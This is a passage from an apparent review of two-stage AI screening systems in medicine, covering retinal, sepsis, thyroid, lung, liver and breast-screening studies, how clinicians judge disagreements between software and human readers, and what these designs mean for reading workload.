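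No clinician took part, so the study counts every referred error as caught. About 79% of the test photographs were abnormal, far more than in ordinary screening. The full system referred 87.4% of photographs from a different population and still exceeded its limit for unsafe results.

### A veto by two networks out of three

Jena and Rayguru (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, tested a second stage that could cancel referrals. A standard network, ResNet50, first screened 5,270 retinal photographs, of which 1,366 showed diabetic retinopathy. For each photograph it flagged, three networks, including ResNet50 itself, estimated the probability of disease. The system cancelled the referral if at least two of the three estimates fell below a low-risk limit.

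The researchers used a separate set of photographs to choose the veto's limit, trying 66 values between 0.05 and 0.70. They accepted only values that kept sensitivity at the target, and if none did, the veto stayed off. The table compares the veto with simpler strategies, and its counts of cases found are calculated from the published totals.

| Strategy | Cases found, 95% target | False alarms, 95% target | Cases found, 90% target | False alarms, 90% target |
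|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 alone | 1,297 | 3,321 | 1,220 | 2,763 |
| ResNet50 with veto | 1,294 | 3,308 | 1,228 | 2,700 |
| Best single network | 1,286 | 3,220 | 1,219 | 2,696 |
| Weighted average of the three | 1,293 | 3,272 | 1,208 | 2,534 |

At the 95% sensitivity target, the veto reduced false alarms only from 3,321 to 3,308. ResNet50 alone was already at 94.9% sensitivity, so the veto could be allowed to cancel hardly any true cases. The networks were also weak, with AUROCs of about 0.75, so many diseased eyes had low scores too. Any limit strict enough to avoid cancelling those cases also left nearly all the false alarms in place.

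Large studies of retinopathy software have reported AUROCs above 0.90, and a veto could achieve more with better networks. The small gain is therefore poor evidence of what a veto could do in a good system. The comparison between strategies is more informative because they all used the same networks. At the 95% target, averaging the three probabilities removed more false alarms than the veto and found almost the same number of cases. Lowering the target to 90% had a much larger effect than either. With ResNet50 alone, it removed 558 false alarms but left 77 more cases undetected.

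Jena and Rayguru suggest that separate screening and veto stages are easier to audit and explain. They did not test this, and all three of their networks are black boxes. As with any veto, patients whose positive screening results are wrongly cancelled never reach a clinician.

### A partly readable check on sepsis alarms

The system closest to a deep network with a readable check predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues ran it live in two emergency departments in San Diego (*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, 2025). The first stage, COMPOSER, scores patients from data such as vital signs and laboratory results. It is a deep-learning model that labels patients unlike those it learned from as "indeterminate" to reduce false alarms (*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality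 of care*).

A score above 0.75 sets off an alarm immediately, and a score below 0.5 sets off no alarm. For scores in between, a language model reads the patient's clinical notes and lists the signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it. Likelihood calculators use these signs to rank the possible diagnoses. The alarm then goes off only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model also finds that a bacterial infection is suspected.

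During six weeks of live use, 754 emergency visits met the study's criteria, and 18.4% of these patients had sepsis. COMPOSER alone, with its usual threshold of 0.6, would have had a positive predictive value of 25.1%. The second stage raised this to 58.2% and cut false alarms by about three quarters. Sensitivity was 70.8% either way, perhaps because the second stage also evaluates patients who score between 0.5 and 0.6, below COMPOSER's usual threshold.

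A simpler second stage, which looked only for signs of sepsis, had a positive predictive value of 36.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from considering other possible diagnoses. This is encouraging for a confirming model that uses different information from the screening model, here the clinical notes.

The system still lacks much of the complete design. When the two stages conflict, software decides whether to raise the alarm, and no clinician reviews the conflict. A sensitivity of 71% is far too low for a model meant to miss very few cases. The second stage is only partly interpretable, because a language model picks out the signs. The prospective results cover the accuracy of the alarms but not patient outcomes. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time, so some of these alarms may have been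 useful.

### Points scores for thyroid and lung nodules

Thyroid and lung nodules are natural places to try the complete design, because doctors already assess them with readable scores.

The American College of Radiology's TI-RADS gives a thyroid nodule points for its features on ultrasound. For example, a nodule gets 3 points if it is taller than it is wide and 2 if its edge is lobulated or irregular. The total and the nodule's size determine whether the patient should have a needle biopsy. *Real-Time AI-Based ACR TI-RADS Classification of Thyroid Nodules on the Ultrasound Console* (Wehmann, Freesmeyer and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial software that identifies the features and calculates the score. A second algorithm, the "AI-Adapter", then changed the total by up to 2 points in either direction, using an undisclosed method.

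This reverses the proposed order, because a black-box model corrects an interpretable score. It also merges the two results into one total, so a doctor has no disagreement to settle.

Among 276 nodules in 118 patients, the adapter reduced recommended biopsies from 118 to 69. No nodule turned out to be cancerous during two years of follow-up, so the study could not show whether the adapter would also downgrade cancers. There is some reason for concern, because two experts had placed 27 nodules in the highest-risk category and the software with its adapter put 9 of these in the two lowest, for which TI-RADS never recommends a biopsy.

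The study also shows how much a points score for images depends on who or what identifies the features. The experts judged 19 nodules to have lobulated or irregular edges, but the software classified only one of them the same way. If the software misidentifies a feature, the total can be wrong even if a doctor confirms the addition.

*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted ACR TI-RADS Assessment of Thyroid Nodules* compares AI-assisted scores with radiologists' scores, so its disagreements are between software and people. AI-assisted scoring put substantially fewer nodules in high-risk categories. But all the nodules had already been biopsied, and only 73 had been surgically removed and examined, so the study could not establish that skipping biopsies would be safe.

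For lung nodules, the Brock model estimates the risk of cancer from four facts about the patient and five about the nodule. *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence generated Brock score to determine malignancy risk* gives the example of a 70-year-old woman with emphysema and a family history of lung cancer. Her risk is 6% if she has a single hazy, smooth-edged 8 mm nodule outside the upper lobes, and 62% if the nodule is 13 mm, partly solid, spiky and in an upper lobe. The study used AI to supply the nodule measurements for the Brock model, and did not use the Brock model to check another model. The AI version was more sensitive and less specific than the standard one, probably because the AI detected many more nodules.

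Two studies collected the data needed to test disagreement but used it for other purposes. *Malignancy risk stratification for pulmonary nodules* compares a deep-learning score with the Brock model on the same nodules. *Potential added value of an AI software with prediction of malignancy* makes a similar comparison for 81 nodules. In the second study, a Brock threshold of 5% flagged 10 of 11 cancers and 12 of 34 benign nodules, while it remained unknown whether the other 36 were cancerous. With both scores for every nodule, researchers could count how often the two conflict and which is right when they do. This would be an easy first test of the design, but only for judging whether a nodule is cancerous, since the Brock model cannot find a nodule that the screening model missed. A review, *Pulmonary nodules*, argues that researchers should judge cancer-risk AI by what it adds to established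 models such as Brock.

No study found so far has paired a deep network with rule-based electrocardiogram (ECG) software, although such software has existed for decades. *Reliability of single-lead electrocardiogram interpretation to detect atrial fibrillation* describes a screening programme in which a nurse took the place of the confirming model. An algorithm found no abnormality in 603 of 2,141 participants. The nurse ruled out a further 1,348, leaving 190 for cardiologists to review.

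### The liver study and its 54.5% saving

Lu, She and colleagues (2025), in *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening*, used two models and involved radiologists at several points. The study simulated ultrasound screening for liver cancer with stored images from eight Chinese hospitals. UniMatch detects lesions, and LivNet then classifies them as benign or malignant. Both are deep networks, and the only explanation for LivNet's results is a heatmap.

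The two models perform different tasks, so they cannot disagree in the way the complete design requires. If UniMatch finds a lesion and LivNet classifies it as benign, both results may be correct.

In the usual procedure, a radiologist reads every image and recalls patients with a lesion of at least 1 cm for a CT or MRI scan. Lu and colleagues compared this procedure with four strategies on 4,021 images.

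| Strategy | What radiologists do | Readings | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual procedure | Read every image | 4,021 | 99.1% | 69.8% |
| 1 | Nothing | 0 | 88.0% | 84.0% |
| 2 | Check images in which UniMatch finds no lesion | 986 | 90.0% | 82.9% |
| 3 | As in strategy 2, and classify all lesions with LivNet's help | 4,186 | 91.6% | 86.9% |
| 4 | As in strategy 2, and check lesions that LivNet calls benign | 1,829 | 95.6% | 78.7% |

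Lu and colleagues preferred strategy 4, in which radiologists read the 986 images where UniMatch had found no lesion and then the 843 that LivNet had classified as benign. They did 1,829 readings in total, 54.5% fewer than usual. The reduction comes from the images LivNet classified as malignant, because those patients went straight to a CT or MRI scan without a radiologist classifying the lesion.

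A saving this large is unlikely in real screening. Strategy 4 sends negative results to radiologists, and most screening results are negative, whereas 57% of the test images showed a malignant lesion. If 1,000 images included 20 with malignant lesions, 80 with benign lesions and 900 with no lesions, radiologists would do about 910 readings at the error rates implied by the study's figures, a saving of about 9%.

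The strategy also missed more cancers than the usual procedure. Its sensitivity was 3.5 percentage points lower, which means it missed about 80 more of the 2,289 images with a malignant lesion. Lu and colleagues count this as no worse than usual because their statistical test allowed a relative loss of 5%.

The figures are also rare evidence of how well people correct a second model's misses. In strategy 2, LivNet's benign results led to about 229 missed malignant images. When radiologists checked those results in strategy 4, they recovered about 128, or just over half. Radiologists seem to do much better at the first human check, where they look for lesions UniMatch missed, but this may only reflect how the simulation worked. The workload figure for strategy 3 implies that they found exactly as many lesions as UniMatch had missed, which suggests that the simulation assumed they made no errors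 at that step.

### A second model that only ranks patients

EndoStrat, a system for stomach screening, has two levels that resemble screening and confirmation. Level 1 flags patients for priority review. Level 2 gives each flagged patient a risk score so that endoscopists can review the highest-risk cases first. Chen, Ma and colleagues (*Endostrat*, 2026) tested the system on past endoscopy images from three centres in one Chinese province.

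Level 2 cannot contradict Level 1 because it has no category for a healthy stomach. One patient in the paper had at most mild inflammation, but Level 1 flagged the images. Level 2 gave a low score of 0.18 and assigned the images to its mildest category, a precancerous change the patient did not have. Level 2's training also started from Level 1's learned parameters, so it would be a poor independent check even if it had a category for healthy stomachs.

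Level 1's sensitivity was 93.0–94.4% across three groups of patients, but it flagged about three quarters of patients without precancerous changes or cancer. It missed 5.8–8.1% of patients with early cancer or abnormal growths that can become cancer. Endoscopists would still review patients labelled low-risk, but later, and the researchers did not measure the effect on workload.

Level 2 ranked patients by severity very well, but the test included only patients with at least a precancerous change. In one group, about two thirds of the patients Level 1 flagged had no such change, so the test is weak evidence of how well Level 2 would order the real queue of flagged patients.

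### Retinal triage without the ambiguous cases

Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, simulated a workflow with one commercial AI system and no second model. An ophthalmologist reads each photograph the software classifies as positive and makes the decision, while nobody looks at the negative ones.

Three specialists had already read all 6,904 photographs without seeing the software's results. To test one specialist, the researchers used the other two as the reference standard and left out any photograph on which those two disagreed. This removed 0.3–0.6% of photographs for blocked retinal veins, 1.2–2.3% for diabetic retinopathy and 6.1–11.6% for age-related macular degeneration. These percentages don't measure how often the software disagreed with a specialist.

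The exclusions matter because a second opinion would be most useful on ambiguous photographs, and because these photographs create more work. For macular degeneration, ophthalmologists had to read 13.5–16.8% of the photographs left after the exclusions, compared with 19.6% of the full set. For diabetic retinopathy, they read only 7.3–8.0%, but average sensitivity fell from 91.7% to 88.4%. Sensitivity fell from 85.7% to 84.5% for macular degeneration and did not change for blocked veins.

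Park and colleagues also tried a lower threshold, chosen to catch 99.5% of cases instead of 99%. For diabetic retinopathy, this reduced the loss of sensitivity from about 3 percentage points to about 1, and ophthalmologists had to read only about one more photograph per hundred. A confirming model added to catch missed cases would have to do better than simply lowering the threshold. For macular degeneration, the lower threshold recovered little sensitivity and raised the share of photographs ophthalmologists had to read to about 18–22%.

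### The nearest studies compared

| Study | Models | Can a clinician read the check? | Who settles disagreements? | Type of study | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulman and colleagues | Two deep networks | No | Nobody; the study only simulates referral | Retrospective | Disagreement improved error detection for a weak first model but not clearly for a stronger one |
| Jena and Rayguru | Three deep networks | No | A two-of-three vote | Retrospective | 3,308 false alarms with the veto, 3,321 without |
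| Shashikumar and colleagues | Deep network, then a language model and likelihood calculators | Partly | Software | Prospective | Positive predictive value rose from 25.1% to 58.2%; sensitivity stayed at 70.8% |
| Wehmann and colleagues | AI-calculated points score, then an undisclosed adapter | The score, but not the adapter | Software merges the results | Prospective | Recommended biopsies fell from 118 to 69; no cancers to test safety |
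| Lu and colleagues | Deep lesion detector, then a deep classifier | No, heatmaps only | The models cannot directly disagree; radiologists check negative results | Retrospective simulation | 54.5% fewer readings; sensitivity fell from 99.1% to 95.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | Deep screening model, then a deep ranking model | No | The models cannot disagree; endoscopists review everyone | Retrospective | Level 1 missed 5.8–8.1% of cancers and abnormal growths |
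| Park and colleagues | One commercial AI system | There is no second model | An ophthalmologist decides on positive results | Retrospective simulation | Ophthalmologists read 7–17% of photographs per disease; sensitivity fell for two of three diseases |

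## Do clinicians settle disagreements correctly?

A two-model design depends on clinicians judging disputed cases correctly. The evidence on how well they do this comes from studies in which an AI system disagreed with a human reader, not with a second model.

Much of that evidence still applies, because in both settings the reviewer searches a long list of disputed cases, most of them healthy people, for the few with disease. But when software flags a mammogram that a radiologist has passed as normal, any cancer in it is one the radiologist missed. In a two-model design, nobody has looked at the image yet, so some of the disputed cancers should be easy to see, and reviewers should recognise more of them. Reviewers also have no colleague's opinion to weigh against the software's, so a habit of siding with colleagues could not affect their decisions.

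### The NHS arbitration study

Warren and colleagues started with the mammograms of 50,000 women, half from each of two London centres. In the human arm, they used the decisions that two readers had recorded at the time. In the AI arm, software made by Google, which employs several of the researchers, replaced the second reader. The software could not process some mammograms, such as those of women with implants, and the final analysis covered 45,602 women.

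Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases. Following each centre's own rule, they reviewed only disagreements at one centre and every proposed recall at the other. Each pair looked at the woman's current and earlier mammograms before seeing the first reader's notes. In the AI arm, they also saw boxes that the software had drawn around suspicious areas, but no score or reason. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before. The group's training included a ten-minute video and 100 practice cases. Their decisions did not affect anyone's care.

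The 39 months of follow-up added interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after a negative result, and next-round cancers, which the next screen found three years later. In the table, "before" counts a woman as recalled if at least one of the two readers wanted to recall her.

| | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all 723 cancers | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
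| Sensitivity, 352 cancers found at the original screen | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Sensitivity, 136 interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Sensitivity, 235 next-round cancers | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

In the study's main test, the AI arm was no worse than the human arm on sensitivity or specificity after arbitration. But arbitration removed most of the AI arm's lead in cancers flagged, which fell from 17% (473 versus 403) to less than 3% (356 versus 347). Of the 136 interval cancers, the AI arm flagged 44 before arbitration and 12 afterwards, compared with 8 in the human arm after arbitration.

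Estimates that leave out arbitration can therefore be far too optimistic. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested the same software on 115,973 women. They calculated that using it as the second reader would raise cancer detection by 17.7% or 20.2%, depending on the centre's arbitration rule, but no arbitrator had seen the cases. The meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* found no clear change in the number of cancers detected across studies in which AI replaced one reader.

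Arbitration removed many false alarms. In the AI arm, it cancelled the recall of about 3,850 women without cancer and 117 with it, or about 33 false alarms removed for each cancer missed. In the human arm, the ratio was about 42 to 1.

The results also give a rough idea of how often a reviewer recognises disease. At the centre that arbitrated every proposed recall, arbitrators in the AI arm confirmed 181 of the 245 cancers that either reader had flagged. They confirmed 91% of those found at the original screen but only 24% of the rest. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, the published totals for both arms combined imply that arbitrators recognised roughly 40% of the cancers they saw.

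In the worked example from the section on shared errors, the serial design found 94 of 100 diseased patients when the reviewer recognised 80% of those among the disagreements. If the reviewer recognised only 40%, the design would find 88. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for two models, because the London arbitrators saw many cancers that earlier readers had overlooked.

### What the software did to the workload

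The software halved the number of screen readings, from 91,204 to 45,602. The saving fell to 46% when Warren and colleagues counted the women whose mammograms the software could not process, because those women would still need two human readers.

At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, arbitrations rose by 142%, from 891 to 2,158. At the other centre they rose by 22%, from 2,558 to 3,125, partly because that centre already arbitrated every proposed recall. The extra arbitration also brought less benefit at the second centre, where specificity stayed at 96.6%, than at the first centre, where it rose from 96.4% to 97.0%.

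Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would fall by 36% at one centre and 44% at the other if an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. With that assumption, their published counts give lower figures of about 33% and 34%. Kelly and colleagues made the same assumption for five screening services and estimated a saving of 32%.

### The 93 overruled cancers

The arbitrators overruled the software on 93 women who had cancer or developed it within the follow-up period. The original screen had found 13 of these cancers. Another 28 were interval cancers and 52 were next-round cancers.

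For 84 of the 93, experts outside the study had recorded where the cancer was or would later appear. Warren and colleagues compared these locations with the software's boxes.

| What the software had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and at least one other area | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Only areas without the cancer | 36 |

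In 36 of the 84 cases, then, the arbitrators were right to reject the area the software had marked, even though the woman had cancer. Recalling her might still have led to a diagnosis, but partly by luck.

Wrong marks may also have made the right ones harder to notice. Women with overruled cancers had an average of 1.27 wrong marks each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. Earlier mammograms probably mattered too. About three quarters of the women with overruled cancers had an earlier mammogram, compared with about half of all women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI arm. The readers said that the earlier images had changed their decision in about two thirds of these cases. An area that has looked the same for three years is usually harmless, and the readers knew that the software did not use earlier images.

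Of the 21 readers who completed a survey afterwards, 15 "somewhat trusted" the software. Twelve thought it flagged too many calcifications, which are small mineral deposits that are usually harmless, and 12 thought it was unreliable for women with earlier mammograms.

The 93 cancers compare with 2,307 false alarms that the arbitrators correctly overruled, out of 3,124 they saw from the software (74%). The software alone had flagged about 105 of the interval and next-round cancers, and the arbitrators overruled it on 80 of them (76%). So for cancers that the original screen had missed, the arbitrators dismissed the software's warnings about as often as its false alarms, and they would have done no worse on these women by rejecting three in four of the warnings at random.

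### A second look in German screening

In the London study, other people judged disagreements between the software and the first reader. A German system prompts the radiologist who read the mammogram as normal to look again. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on its use at 12 sites in the PRAIM study. The team included staff of Vara, which makes the German system.

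Two radiologists read each mammogram, and either could choose to use the software. It tags clearly unsuspicious examinations as normal. For the most suspicious ones, it has a "safety net", an alert that appears only after the radiologist calls the examination normal. The alert marks the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to look again. For 260,739 women, at least one of the two radiologists used the software.

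| Step | Number | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The software rated the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| The radiologist called it normal and saw the alert | 2,233 | 56% |
| The radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 | 48% |
| The woman had a recall | 541 | 50% |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 | 38% |

The radiologists changed their minds about half the time. The accepted cases then went to a consensus conference, where at least the two readers and a senior radiologist could still decide against recall. The 204 cancers were 12% of all those found in the AI group, and 61 of them were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that does not always become dangerous. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed the 204 cancers, although the other radiologist might have flagged some of the same women.

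Nobody yet knows whether the radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues plan to use two to three years of follow-up to find out. The radiologists seem to have looked at the alerts before dismissing them, since they spent a median of 99 seconds on safety-net examinations, compared with 30 seconds on those for which the software made no confident prediction.

Disagreements in the opposite direction rarely led to a cancer diagnosis. Radiologists sent 8,032 examinations to consensus that the software had tagged as normal. These examinations led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses, so about 1% of the recalled women had cancer, compared with 38% of those recalled after an accepted alert. A rule that cleared every examination tagged as normal would have avoided these recalls but missed the 20 cancers.

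Overall, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, and the recall rate was slightly lower in the AI group. PRAIM was not a randomised trial. Some radiologists opened the software mainly for examinations it had already tagged as normal, so the researchers reweighted the data to correct for this.

### AI as a third reader

A clinic can also keep both human readers and add software as a third. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, tested this prospectively in 15,356 women at one German screening unit. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result. An examination went to a consensus conference if either radiologist found it suspicious or the software gave it the highest score, 10. Everyone at the conference could see the software's result.

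The software added 861 cases to the 1,403 that the radiologists had sent to consensus. The conference recalled 149 of the added cases, and 10 of those 149 had cancer. This raised recalls from 689 to 838 and detected cancers from 105 to 115. Cancer was found in 6.7% of the extra recalls, compared with 15.2% of the others.

Nine of the 10 extra cancers were invasive, and all nine were of a type that tends to grow slowly. Lehnen and colleagues acknowledge that some might never have caused harm. The software gave a lower score to 13 cancers that the radiologists caught, including four triple-negative tumours, an aggressive type. The numbers are small, and follow-up was too short to show how many of the 712 women the conference did not recall had a cancer that everyone missed.

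Two other prospective studies sent similar cases for human review. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues used software as a third reader for 54,991 women in Sweden. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) reviewed the cases of women in Scotland whom the software flagged for recall but routine double reading did not. The table shows their results alongside the German ones.

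| Study | Cases for which AI prompted review | Recalls | Cancers | Cancers per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dembrower and colleagues | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 1.0 |
| de Vries and colleagues | 1,345 | 55 (4.1%) | 11 | 0.8 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 861 | 149 (17.3%) | 10 | 1.2 |
| Eisemann and colleagues, alerts shown | 2,233 | 541 (24.2%) | 204 | 9.1 |

The last row is so different partly because the alert covered only the most suspicious examinations and could appear when just one radiologist had cleared the mammogram. In the other three studies, the cases had already been cleared by both radiologists or in the full routine double-reading process.

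The Scottish study also shows that arbitrators can change their minds. Four of its 11 extra cancers were in women whom arbitrators had already cleared. Reviewers recalled these women only after the software's result prompted another look.

### When software contradicts a cardiologist

Outside breast screening, *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (Mahdavi, White and colleagues, 2026) studied software that reads stress echocardiograms. Doctors use these ultrasound scans of the heart, taken at rest and under exertion, to look for narrowed coronary arteries. The data came from 854 patients in a trial that gave clinicians the software's report.

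The software rejected 222 of the scans because of poor image quality, while the clinicians found 10 inconclusive. Where both gave a result, they agreed on 512 patients (82%) and disagreed on 113. In 77 of the disagreements, the clinician saw signs of disease and the software rated the risk as low. In the other 36, the reverse was true. Disagreement was more common among patients with diabetes, high blood pressure or known coronary disease. The study did not establish whether the clinicians or the software were right.

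Mahdavi and colleagues separately asked 61 British consultant cardiologists what they would do in a hypothetical case where an AI tool contradicted them. The question did not concern this software. If they had diagnosed disease and the AI had found none, the cardiologists said they would need to be 69% sure of their diagnosis, on average, to take no further action. If the AI had found disease and they had not, they would need to be 65% sure. Those with more confidence in AI said they would need to be surer of their own judgment to ignore it, but only when they had diagnosed the disease themselves.

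Most often, they said they would order more tests. Others would ask a colleague or go back through the patient's records, and only a few would do nothing. They seem more open-minded than the London arbitrators, who usually declined to recall the woman, which is what ordering more tests means in breast screening. But the survey recorded only what respondents said they would do, and they might act differently in practice.

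### Sound rejection or undue distrust?

When a clinician overrules software and the patient turns out to have cancer, the clinician may have correctly judged that the image showed too little to act on, or may have discounted good evidence because it came from a machine. In *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, a Google research blog post about the London study, Xi and Golden (2026) say that arbitrators "mistakenly overruled" the software on the 93 cancers. They call for work to build experts' trust and explain AI results better.

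The best evidence that clinicians distrust the software comes from Sweden. Consensus discussions there recalled 14.2% of women flagged by one radiologist alone, but only 4.6% of those flagged by the software alone. Among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged by the software had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by a radiologist.

This doesn't prove that the panel held the software to a stricter standard. Suppose the software flags 95 women with obviously harmless calcifications and 5 with suspicious lumps, while a radiologist flags 100 women with borderline shadows. A panel that applied the same standard to every image would recall few of the women the software flagged and many of those the radiologist flagged, and would find more cancer per recall in the software's group.

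Another comparison from the same trial is harder to explain this way. The panel recalled 57.2% of women flagged by two radiologists but not the software, and found 9 cancers among 629 women. It recalled only 38.6% of those flagged by the software and one radiologist, and found 61 cancers among 632 women. The panel evidently gave more weight to a second radiologist's flag than to the software's, although the software's flag was the better predictor of cancer.

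The London figures support the same conclusion. Arbitrators cleared 2,400 women whom the software had flagged, and 93 of them (3.9%) had cancer. The published totals imply that arbitrators in the same arm also cleared about 1,570 women whom only the first human reader had flagged. Of these, 24 (about 1.5%) had cancer. The flags that arbitrators dismissed were therefore more than twice as likely to be right if they came from the software rather than the human reader.

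But the software may respond to patterns that people cannot see, and arbitrators who looked carefully and saw nothing would produce the same figures. Studies of interval cancers suggest that this happens often. In Norway, *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location* examined 120 interval cancers to which software had given its highest score. The software had marked the right place in 93, but four radiologists who knew about the cancers judged only 25 of the 120 (21%) to be both correctly marked and possibly visible at screening. That share is close to the quarter or so of the software's interval cancers that the London arbitrators let through, though the two programmes used different software.

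Other reviews found visible signs in a larger share of cancers, but still a minority. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, report that radiologists could see signs of cancer in 37 of 119 Swiss cases. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a study of three-dimensional mammography, classified 18 of 46 cancers as clearly missed or showing a small but significant sign.

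Recalling more of the women whom only the software flags may not help much either. The panel in the study by Lehnen and colleagues recalled about four times the share of these women that the Swedish and Scottish reviewers did, but found about the same number of cancers per 100 cases. This comparison is only suggestive, because the numbers of cancers are small and the software differed. In London, recalling all 2,400 women would have meant about 25 false alarms for each cancer, even if further tests had found all 93 cancers, compared with the programme's usual ratio of between 4 and 5.

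Most of the rejections look reasonable given what the arbitrators could see. The most likely exceptions are the 24 cancers that the software had marked correctly, with no other marks. Better explanations might have led arbitrators to accept some of those marks, but would not have helped with cancers they could not see. For those cancers, it would help to know how often a warning of that strength is right. The London arbitrators did not have this information because the software showed them boxes without scores.

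Three kinds of data would help separate sound rejection from distrust:

- **Blind re-reading.** Experts who do not know the outcomes would read the overruled cancers mixed with overruled false alarms. If they recalled the cancers no more often than the false alarms, there was probably nothing for the arbitrators to see. The Norwegian radiologists knew that every woman had cancer, which makes faint signs easier to find.
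- **Swapped labels.** Arbitrators would see the same marked area, described to some of them as a colleague's finding and to others as the software's. If they recalled fewer women when the label said software, the cause would be distrust, because the images would be identical. Warren and colleagues could not test this, since their readers always knew which marks came from the software.
- **Follow-up of dismissed cases.** The Swedish panel cleared 1,800 women whom only the software had flagged and 1,595 whom only one radiologist had flagged. Cancer registries could show how many in each group later fell ill. To compare like with like, the panel would also need to have recorded how suspicious each image looked.

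The label experiment would be especially useful for a two-model design. In a serial design, the positive result in every disagreement comes from the black-box model. If clinicians distrust results that come without reasons, they will lean towards clearing the patient in each disagreement. Researchers could measure this by showing clinicians the same disputed images with the two models' names swapped.

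## How much work does reviewing disagreements save or create?

Studies of AI in screening usually measure workload by counting how many times a person reads a case. That count leaves out how long each reading takes, how senior the reader must be, and how many follow-up tests result, so a design that halves the number of readings can save much less than half the work.

### Readings, minutes and follow-up tests

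In Norway's breast screening programme, two radiologists read every mammogram, and a consensus meeting discusses any that either finds suspicious. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) estimated the time radiologists spent on about 247,000 examinations in 2024.

| Task | Share of examinations | Radiologist time for each | Total, in working years |
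|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 100% | 2 radiologists × 1 minute | 6.5 |
| Consensus | 7.2% | 2.5 radiologists × 5 minutes | 2.9 |
| Follow-up after recall | 3.2% | 60 minutes | 6.2 |

Replacing one of the two readers with software would save a minute per woman. A recall takes an hour, so recalling one more woman in 60 would cancel the saving, and that would raise the recall rate from 3.2% to only about 4.8%. Hovda and colleagues calculate that a rise to 5.5% would add 4.6 working years, more than the 3.3 that the software would save. Reading takes up only 9% of radiologists' time at the Norwegian centres, so halving it would free less than 5%.

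Long reviews of disagreements can also cancel out the time saved by having fewer readings. In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, replacing the second reader with AI raised the simulated arbitration rate from 3.3% to 12.3%. For every 100 mammograms, this saved 100 readings and added 9 arbitrations. Total reading and arbitration time falls by 45% if an arbitration takes as long as a reading, by 30% if it takes four times as long, and by almost nothing if it takes 11 times as long.

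That is plausible. Hovda and colleagues deliberately used generous times, but in the Norwegian screening database a reading takes 41 seconds on average and a consensus discussion takes 2 minutes 12 seconds. Because two or three radiologists take part, a discussion uses about as much of their combined time as eight readings. At that ratio, the saving would be about 12%, whereas with the generous times the workload would rise by 5%. However, many of the added arbitrations may be quicker than usual because they concern obvious false alarms.

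Software also tends to remove the quicker readings. In the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations that the software had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the rest. The tagged examinations made up 59% of the total but only about 46% of the reading time. The tag may have made radiologists read faster, so the gap could be smaller without it. The 38% saving in the Dutch mammography study is also measured in examinations rather than reading time.

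Screening software may save time for some staff while adding work for more senior staff. In the simulation by Kelly and colleagues, software cut screening readings across five NHS services from 249,916 to 133,943 and raised arbitration readings from 7,740 to 12,408. In the services that let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate, the software would mostly reduce radiographers' work and increase that of the senior staff who arbitrate.

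The same arithmetic applies to a two-model design. In the serial example from the section on shared errors, a clinician reviews 1,836 disagreements instead of all 2,077 people the screening model flagged. At a minute per review, this saves four hours. If examining the confirming model's evidence adds eight seconds to each review, the saving disappears.

Follow-up tests could take far more time than the review. Of the 241 people whom the clinic refers without review, 158 are healthy. If each referral takes an hour, as in the Norwegian estimate, these false alarms take 158 hours. Reviewing all 241 cases would take four hours, which the clinician would make up by clearing just five healthy people. Saving work is therefore not a reason to skip the review, but a clinic might skip it because the clinician might wrongly clear some of the 82 or so patients in the group.

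### Live and simulated results in the GEMINI study

GEMINI, a Scottish study by de Vries and colleagues, covers one workflow that adds work and several that save it. The researchers ran one commercial AI system on the mammograms of 10,889 women who also had routine double reading, so the disagreements were between software and people.

In the live part, senior readers reviewed the 1,345 cases that the software had flagged for recall but routine reading had cleared. This could only add work, because the software replaced no readers. The extra review raised the number of readings by 6% and recalls by 11.3%, and found the 11 extra cancers described in the previous section.

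The 6% increase is based on one reviewer per case, but two or three senior readers took part in each review. Counting all of them would put the increase at roughly 12–18%. Most reviews were short, however. A team member timed them with a stopwatch, and the table leaves out 10 cases with no recorded time.

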